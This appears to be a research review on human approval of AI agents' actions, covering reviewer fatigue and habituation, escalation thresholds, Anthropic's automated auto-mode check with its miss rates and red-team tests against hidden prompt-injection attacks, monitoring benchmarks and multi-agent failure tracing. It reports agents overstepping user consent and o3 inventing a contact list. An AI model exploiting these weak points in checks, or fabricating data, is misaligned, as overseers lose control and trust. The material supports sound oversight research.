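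The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably become used to approving agents' code and were inspecting it less. But the code may also have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable. The main agents in the study all received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

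The first of their three arguments for habituation is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. This is weak evidence, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

They also found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Among 343 reviewers analyzed individually, 65% tended to approve more as they gained experience, and 46% tended to approve more at later dates. If better agents were the main cause of rising approval, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and assigned them more of those.

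In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 31% in January to 42% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. This rules out a general relaxation of standards as the main cause. The remaining explanations are that agents' code improved or that reviewers stopped looking closely at agents' code in particular.

The time reviewers took doesn't settle the question either. The median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer queues, since the data don't show how long anyone spent reading.

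Bugs found later in the approved changes would be a better test. The extra approvals would look justified if approved changes caused no more problems at the end of the period than at the beginning, but if problems increased along with approvals, reviewers had probably become less careful.

### Requests that nobody reads

People seem more careful in their own accounts than in Anthropic's experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, and 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

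In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If so, they should catch more of the dangerous requests than their general habits suggest. But a survey can't show whether they are more careful with their own files than Anthropic's testers were in a test environment, or whether they overestimate their care, like the participants who were confident in faulty code.

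Sometimes the agent never asks for approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Of these, 105 involved user review. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, a prompt appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. One prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in that file. A reviewer would have had to open the file to find the danger.

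These numbers are not failure rates. The collection leaves out most successes, because people rarely file a public report when they read a prompt and stop a bad command, and it includes 83 flaws with no demonstrated harm. The reports do show that protection depends on more than a reviewer's catch rate, which applies only when the agent asks for approval.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If reviewers in the other 75% caught 60% of dangerous actions, as in Yan's experiment, and dangerous actions were equally common in both groups of sessions, reviewers would stop 45% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 60%). At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about 10%.

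## Can asking for more approvals make a system less safe?

If reviewers can catch dangerous actions only when an agent asks for approval, a company might make its agents ask more often. But each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. If the extra requests are mostly harmless, the reviewer may become less likely to catch a dangerous one.

Approval requests can quickly take up more time than a manager has. Suppose the pump company has 20 agents, and each makes six requests an hour. The manager then receives 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each and no time for other work. If a careful reading takes two minutes, one person can keep up with only five agents. The remaining requests must wait in a queue or be read less carefully.

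Rejections can add to the number of approval requests. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial, and the new route may need approval too.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a budget that the approval gate spends. In this model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

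r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the request's position in the reviewer's workload and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to C. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. At 120 requests an hour, the pump company manager's catch rate would fall to 20% in just over half an hour.

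### Two ways to miss a dangerous action

Companies can reduce the reviewer's load with an automated check that gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the reviewer. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

A dangerous action can get through if the check doesn't send it to the reviewer, or if an overloaded reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold for review makes the first kind of miss rarer and the second more common.

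Suppose the company's agents propose 100 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the manager has a capacity of 25. The check is good but imperfect, so the 40 highest-scoring actions include nine of the ten dangerous ones. The table applies Turan's formula, assuming dangerous actions are spread evenly through the manager's queue.

| Actions sent to the manager | Dangerous ones among them | Missed by the check | Missed by the manager | Total missed |
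|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending every action for approval is less safe than sending only 20, even though the check then misses four dangerous ones. Turan calls this pattern an inverted U because safety rises and then falls as the share of actions sent for approval increases. An attacker can also exploit a high volume of requests to get a harmful one approved.

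The pattern depends on the check distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the company picked 40 actions at random to send for approval, on average only four would be dangerous, and 6.2 of the ten dangerous actions would get through. Sending all 100 for approval would then be safer.

### What Turan found

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, and labelled each by hand. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Turan counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Turan chose many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, scored the rest.

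Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and assigned a penalty to each mistake: 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for sending the reviewer a safe one. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. When Turan added the reviewer who tires to the model and counted the dangerous actions that got through, escalating almost everything was no longer the best policy.

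| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions got through at the safest rate, compared with about 47 when the reviewer received everything. Many of these actions merely needed approval, so the figures don't measure how often disasters would happen.

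Turan attributes the high miss rates to the check's weakness on hard cases. By the formula, however, even a perfect check would have let about 37% of the dangerous actions through, because it would have sent all 83 to a reviewer whose attention starts to decline after 25. The main difficulty is that two-thirds of the actions in the collection were dangerous.

This also makes 64% a poor guide for a real company. All three of the safest rates are close to 66%, the share of actions that Turan labelled dangerous, so they probably depend more on the mix of actions in the collection than on the reviewer. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a good check could escalate a far smaller share.

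### Who decides which actions are risky?

The results also depend on Turan's labels, which other people might dispute. To check this, Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions.

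Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. No single escalation rate can be right for both, because a check that perfectly followed the cautious reviewer would escalate 64% of the actions, while one that followed the pragmatic reviewer would escalate 30%.

Turan's instructions told the model how cautious to be in each role, which created some of this disagreement. Real reviewers in one company might agree more because they share rules and experience, or less because one model playing three roles can make the same mistake in all of them. The pump company could check how often its own reviewers agree by having two managers separately label the same 50 past requests. If they disagree about many of them, the company needs to decide which requests it wants to stop before it adjusts the threshold.

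### Two earlier models of limited reviewers

Turan presents the work as an application of existing ideas, not a new theory. Two of these ideas come from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

Most of this research assumes that people are equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates people who improve during a short warm-up and then become less accurate as they handle more cases themselves. Its method, FALCON, learns by trial and error which cases to pass to a person, based on the case and the person's workload so far. It also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits.

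In tests on four collections of images, including everyday objects and tissue samples, FALCON's average accuracy across different ways of dividing the work between a simulated person and an AI was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. On the everyday objects, the advantage was five points when the simulated person tired quickly, but less than one point when the person stayed accurate. In the second case, dividing the work gave no clear benefit over leaving it all to either the person or the AI.

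The researchers did not test FALCON with people. Their only check against human data used a curve from an earlier study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. When they gave a simulated person this decline, FALCON still did better than the other methods. They acknowledge that the model treats every case as equally tiring. It also resets fatigue between sessions and leaves out recovery during them.

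Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, studied a team of reviewers who can each handle a limited number of cases. Their method, DeCCaF, works in three steps:

1. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent.
2. Another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly. It can learn this from past cases that only one person reviewed.
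3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so that the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their limit.

Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best reviewer can't take every case. If one analyst is slightly better at everything, DeCCaF assigns that analyst the cases where their advantage is largest.

Alves and colleagues worked mainly at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a model sharing the cases. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios it did significantly better than an established method that the researchers had adapted to respect the same limits. In the sixth, it was not reliably better than assigning cases at random.

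DeCCaF assumes that analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first. It can work within a limit of 40 cases a day but can't be used to determine whether 40 is the right limit. FALCON does model a decline in accuracy, but only for one person, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. Turan's model includes both a reviewer whose accuracy declines and the fact that some mistakes are worse than others, but it covers a setting where actions go ahead if they aren't reviewed.

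### Does the measured decline fit the model?

The inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each request beyond their capacity. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the assumption, since testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

But even the testers' early catch rate was below 20%, the lowest rate the reviewer reaches in Turan's model. With only two figures, we also can't tell whether attention holds steady up to some capacity and then falls, or declines from the first request. The radiologists started much higher and declined slowly, by about 0.12 percentage points per image, compared with two points per request in Turan's model.

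These differences change which escalation rate is safest. The next table uses the same company, with 100 actions a day, but replaces Turan's reviewer with two others. The first catches 78% of dangerous actions at the start and declines steadily to 66%, like the radiologists. The second catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly based on Anthropic's result.

| Actions sent to the manager | Missed in total, Turan's reviewer | Missed in total, slow decline | Missed in total, low catch rate |
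|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 70 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

For the reviewer with the slow decline, sending 70 actions is best and sending all 100 is nearly as good. For the one with the low catch rate, at least 8.5 of the ten dangerous actions get through whatever the company chooses. In that case, the company would gain more from helping the manager recognise danger than from adjusting the escalation rate.

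### When people switch the requests off

Too many approval requests can also reduce safety by driving people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. About 48% of active command-line users have written rules that in practice allow any command, such as a rule approving everything run through Python.

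Zhong and colleagues conclude from their incident reports that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian warn that such permissions silently widen what the agent may do. A user who clicks "always allow" on a busy afternoon may leave that permission in place for months.

Turan's model doesn't include reviewers who switch the approval gate off. Suppose extra requests raise the share of dangerous actions that a company's reviewers catch from 40% to 60%, but lead 40% of the reviewers to switch the gate off. The overall share caught then falls to 36% (0.6 × 60%), even if the remaining reviewers never get tired.

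People who switch off approval requests may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the agent's work as a whole. But an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

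### When reviewers should still see everything

Sending every action to a reviewer remains the safest choice when the reviewers have enough capacity. In Turan's model, four managers who can each review 25 actions would cover all 100 and miss none of the ten dangerous ones. Two managers sharing all 100 would miss 1.3 of the dangerous ones, slightly fewer than a single manager would miss by reviewing only the 40 riskiest actions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, adding reviewers, slowing the agents down or pausing the less important ones.

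The order of the requests also matters. In the model, a harmless request does damage only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could see the riskiest requests first, adding the rest at the end would do no harm, because even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous actions that would otherwise go unchecked. This works only if the agents can wait while requests collect and the check ranks them well. If the check can't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones at all, ranking won't help, but the reviewer should still see every request.

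A company can also send a reviewer every instance of one type of action that could do serious harm, and leave most other actions to the automated check. Anthropic, which made its own check the default, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If ten of the pump company's 120 requests an hour are payments to new bank accounts, and the check handles the other 110, the manager has six minutes for each payment.

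## Which ways of asking for approval keep human review effective?

Even with six minutes for each payment, the manager needs to see the right information at the right time. The company can ask for approval before each risky action, before a whole task, or just once for a general rule. It can also let software make most decisions, or review the agents' work after they act.

| Design | What the reviewer has to do | Evidence so far |
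|---|---|---|
| Sort actions by risk | Judge the few actions that could do lasting harm | Simulations support it, but in Yan's experiment people judged a shorter list no better |
| Approve a plan | Judge a whole task before it starts | Users reject many more plans than single actions, but perhaps not for safety reasons |
| Standing rules | Decide in advance what agents may do | In Yan's experiment, more overreach went ahead than with separate approvals |
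| Automated check | Step in when the check keeps blocking an agent | Several tests, mostly run or paid for by the company that sells the check |
| Review afterwards | Find mistakes and reverse them | Mostly proposals, and people often miss errors in finished work |

### Sorting actions by risk and reversibility

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, that affect outsiders, or for which the system's confidence is low.

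Reversibility matters because a missed mistake costs less when it can be undone. In the earlier example, a careful reading costs about $3 and saves an average of $40 on each $50,000 payment. If the bank could recover 90% of the money from a false payment, reading would save only $4.

A company can also make some actions easier to reverse. If the agents prepare payments all day but the bank sends them at 5 p.m., the manager has until then to cancel a false one. Suppliers wait a few hours longer for their money, and the delay helps only if someone checks the payments before then.

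It can be hard to tell which actions are risky. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mouse click is dangerous if it confirms a destructive operation. A rule that treats all clicks on websites as safe would let an agent click "pay now". Anthropic's automated check now looks at whether a code upload is going to a public or a private destination, because the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. The pump company's rules would similarly need to depend on the amount and the bank account, since most payments are harmless.

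### Approving a plan or a rule in advance

An agent can ask for approval of one plan instead of sending dozens of separate requests, which lets the reviewer see what the steps add up to. A manager learns very little from a request to open a supplier's website, but a manager who knows that the factory needs 400 motors will see that a plan to buy 4,000 by Friday looks wrong.

But a plan can't include decisions that only come up during the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent whose plan they could edit before it started. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed the estimate,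 and none of them found the right answer.

Agents may also depart from an approved plan, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. A company could require a new approval whenever an agent changes something important, such as the supplier or the total price.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer networks, recommends giving the reviewer a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the completed checks, a plan for introducing the change in stages, the triggers for undoing it, and links to the evidence. For a new supplier, the pump company's bundle might include the original email, the bank account and a small first order. The paper warns that such a bundle doesn't guarantee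 a good decision.

Standing rules move the decision even earlier, before anyone knows the task. They work without the reviewer's attention only when they always allow or always forbid an action, and forbidding is safer. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic has a category of actions that the automated mode's check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

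"Always" rules are safer when they are narrow. The pump company could set one that covers only price lookups on three named websites and expires after a month. A rule that allows any Python program lets an agent do almost anything, so Claude Code ignores such rules while its automated check is on. They apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### How Anthropic's automated check works

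An automated check can judge each action in context, which a fixed rule can't do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how its check handles an action:

1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that only read or search, actions covered by the user's narrow rules, and edits to files inside the project. Users can review these edits later in the project's version history.
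2. For everything else, a model quickly answers whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the action again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the session ends.

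The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the checking model directly. But the checking model also can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels order 417, the checking model can't determine whether the agent got the number from a supplier's email or made it up.

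Groups of agents need an extra check because a subagent receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so whatever the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. The check examines each task when the orchestrator delegates it, and can refuse it. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back, but at that point it only adds a warning for the orchestrator. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, warnings alone kept almost no errors out of the final result.

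Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. That tradeoff can be worthwhile. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the full check would stop about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six blocks would be correct. For the careful reviewer in the earlier example, fewer than one in 50 rejections were correct.

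The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if the pump company's manager tells an agent to sort out an overdue invoice, that isn't permission to pay a new bank account.

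Letting an agent retry after a block creates another risk. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because similar attempts will probably get similar answers. But a limit of three blocks still lets an agent try more than once.

### Who benefits from the check

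Later tests found fewer misses, though on different kinds of cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

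Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, so the results on the unseen ones are more informative. Among the unseen attacks, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its new miss rate would be just under 8%. Neither the 12% nor the 8% replaces the 17%, which came from agents that did too much while trying to help.

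Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the check had almost nothing to prevent. The test's results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are better evidence for automated review in general. Automated review in Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, so its current results may differ.

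In March, Anthropic described the check as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August, the company made it the default for many users, after it had caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. That decision is consistent with the March assessment because few of the testers reviewed commands carefully.

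People may not know how careful they are. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who left a fault in the code were still confident in the code. Before replacing its manager's review with an automated check, the pump company should test both on the same requests.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published test data cover only Claude Code, where many mistakes affect files that a programmer can restore. An agent that handles email may make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending a private document to the wrong person. However, users who can't judge a technical request may gain more from an automated check than programmers do.

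### Showing reviewers the decisions that matter

People still have to judge the cases that reach them, and a complete record of an agent's work is often too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, who had to decide whether an agent's finished answer was right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

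Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them is wrong. The list instead drew attention to choices the agent had made without asking, such as assuming that the family at the aquarium lived outside the state.

The researchers then added the list to the full record and tested this design with 12 new people. The counts in the first two rows of the table are inferred from the published averages.

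| | Full record | Full record with list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design didn't help people find more errors, and it made them more confident when they missed one. It may have made them faster, but with so few participants the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could search the web, and many repeated the agent's task themselves, which may have hidden some of the design's benefit.

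The green ticks on the list may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed it as met. At the pump company, a summary based on the agents' shared notes would similarly show the manager a tick beside the claim that a supplier had discontinued a seal.

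A monitor could instead look for important decisions in the original evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this using AgentMonBench, a set of 300 software cases. In 100 cases, the researchers removed requirements from the instructions, and the monitor had to find the choices the instructions no longer covered. In another 100, they changed how the software behaved in ways its existing tests did not detect. The last 100 came from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor received only what happened before the objection.

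The researchers also developed a method that sorts the evidence into separate activities and links related ones. For a coding session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and response. In the real sessions, the method raised the share of cases in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence, and it did so for all eight models. The share ranged from 34% to 55% without the method and from 37% to 61% with it. Even the best monitor cited no correct evidence in about four out of ten cases.

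Monitors did worse on longer sessions, which are also the hardest for people to follow. For three of the models, the average share of cases with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The new method raised the share for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also used the method in five research tasks with Codex. In one, Codex's test of a connection to an outside service had passed only because it reused an old response. With the method, Codex told the user that the live connection was still untested. These cases illustrate how such a monitor could help, but the main experiments tested models, not whether people made better decisions with their help. The real sessions also include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, which may be easier to find than unnoticed ones.

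### Reviewing work afterwards

A company can let agents finish their work and then check some of it. This interrupts the reviewer less and lets them see the whole result. A random sample will probably catch a frequent fault but miss a rare one. If the pump company's manager checks a random 2% of orders each week, a fault that affects 100 orders has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample, while a single false order has a 2% chance.

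People may also miss faults in the work they do check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped with large amounts of work by glancing at outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. A glance might catch an order for ten times too many motors, but probably not an agent's choice of the wrong supplier after misreading an email. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people therefore need to supervise agents while they work.

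AI companies already leave most of this work to monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The paper also reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions go on to further review. These figures, which the companies reported voluntarily, don't show that the reviews are inadequate, because the monitors may be good at selecting the most important cases. But people would also have to read some unflagged transcripts to find out what the monitors miss.

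Finding a mistake is useful only if someone can reverse it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo its actions. One mistake can lead to several actions. For example, the pump company would need to cancel the order for the wrong seals, recover the deposit and correct the shared note. If the supplier has already shipped the seals, the company may have to pay for them anyway.

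### Workload limits, breaks and planted tests

Better approval requests won't help a reviewer who has too many of them. Reid and colleagues propose workload limits for each reviewer and each level of risk. To see whether a limit is working, a company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. Turan's simulation and the decline among Anthropic's testers support such limits only indirectly, and neither shows what the limits should be.

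Breaks and rotation are common in other kinds of monitoring. European aviation security rules normally let screeners view X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time, then require at least ten minutes of other work or rest. It is not known whether the same schedule would help people who approve agents' actions. It should help if their attention drifts, but not if they don't understand the requests. Rotation can also leave reviewers without context. For example, a manager who takes over at noon may not know that a colleague confirmed a supplier's new bank account that morning.

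To test whether reviewers are catching dangerous requests, Reid and colleagues suggest adding artificial errors or past near-misses to the normal queue. Experts with plenty of time would first establish the right answer for each past case. If reviewers then catch 90% of these cases when they have time but only 50% in a busy queue, the workload is a large part of the problem.

A company needs many planted tests for a reliable result. If the manager catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At one test per working day, the pump company would need about five months to collect 100. It must also make sure a planted payment can't go out even if the manager approves it.

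The tests may also make reviewers more alert. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to measure screeners' performance and keep them attentive. But in Becker and colleagues' experiments, practice on one kind of target helped much less with another, so the company should vary its planted errors. No experiment described here tested this effect on people who approve agents' actions.

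Reid and colleagues also propose reserving some decisions for people, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. For example, the manager might check every tenth invoice without the agents' help. This is plausible given what psychologists know about automation, but it is still only a proposal where AI agents are concerned, and the right share of decisions is unknown.

When several agents work together, a reviewer also needs to understand how one agent's work led to another's. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished task, including where someone could have stepped in, and measuring how much they get right. A manager could pass the planted test by recognising a false payment, but would fail this one if they couldn't trace the payment to the misread email.

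### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

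These requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The pump company's purchasing agents would probably not count as high-risk.

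Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it, since Parasuraman and Manzey found it even in experts. The article also requires a way to stop the system, but this helps only if someone notices a problem.

Ben Green makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable. When the system fails, people may blame the human overseer instead of those who chose the system.

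Suppose an agent gets 5% of payments wrong, and the pump company would accept an error rate of at most 1%. If the company assumes that the manager catches 90% of the errors, it expects 0.5% of payments to be wrong after review and buys the system. If the manager actually catches 14% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 4.3% of payments are still wrong. Although the review reduces errors, the company would not have bought the system without it.

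Green proposes that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision before the agency uses the system. His examples mostly concern algorithms that advise officials, while agents can act by themselves. The AI Act also requires accuracy and risk management, so it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. But his demand for evidence applies just as well to approval gates, and planted tests are one way for a company to provide it.

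### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agent risks, which draws on input from AI developers, concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. It recommends asking for decisions at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, while also monitoring agents and reviewing actions in batches. Companies would relax these requirements as agents prove reliable.

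It takes a long record to show that an agent is reliable. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous action in 3,000. A company therefore needs about 3,000 actions without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. It may have to start counting again when it changes the model, the instructions or the other agents.

The record is also only as reliable as the manager's checks. Suppose three of the 3,000 actions were dangerous and the manager catches 14% of dangerous actions. There is then a 64% chance that the manager approved all three. In that case, a company that counts every approved action as a success will see a perfect record and ask the manager to review even less.

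## How can failures be detected and contained across a whole system of agents?

An approval gate shows the manager one action at a time, which can hide a failure that involves several agents. For example, the pump company bought seals it didn't need after misreading a supplier's email. The stock agent's log contained the email and the agent's note, the ordering agent's log the note and the order, and the payment agent's log the order and the deposit. Two of the three logs show an agent doing its job correctly. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the email in the first log with the order in the second.

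### Failures that no single log contains

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a set of files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file named after it. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

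Someone who read only the later agents' logs would have seen a sensible search for the contents of a file. The problem shows up only when someone traces the file back to the agent that created it and finds that the file had no source. The error spread through the file, without any message between agents, so a log of messages alone would not have shown it either.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why the cause of a failure can be hard to find. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, as when agents crowd onto the same server. They think better record-keeping can address the first two. Research on diagnosis suggests this is too optimistic about the second, because models often fail to find the decisive step even in a complete record.

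### What to record

The record should cover the whole chain of work, including each action, handoff and intermediate result. It should also include what each agent received, which many logs leave out. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing information using 220 failed runs of three agent systems. A model that searched the full records found the step responsible for the failure 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the researchers also removed the descriptions of the agents and the system.

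The researchers collected these records with software that sits between the agents and the language model and copies everything that passes through. A company can therefore start recording without rewriting its agents. But the copies will contain invoices, bank details and private messages, so the company has to limit who can read them.

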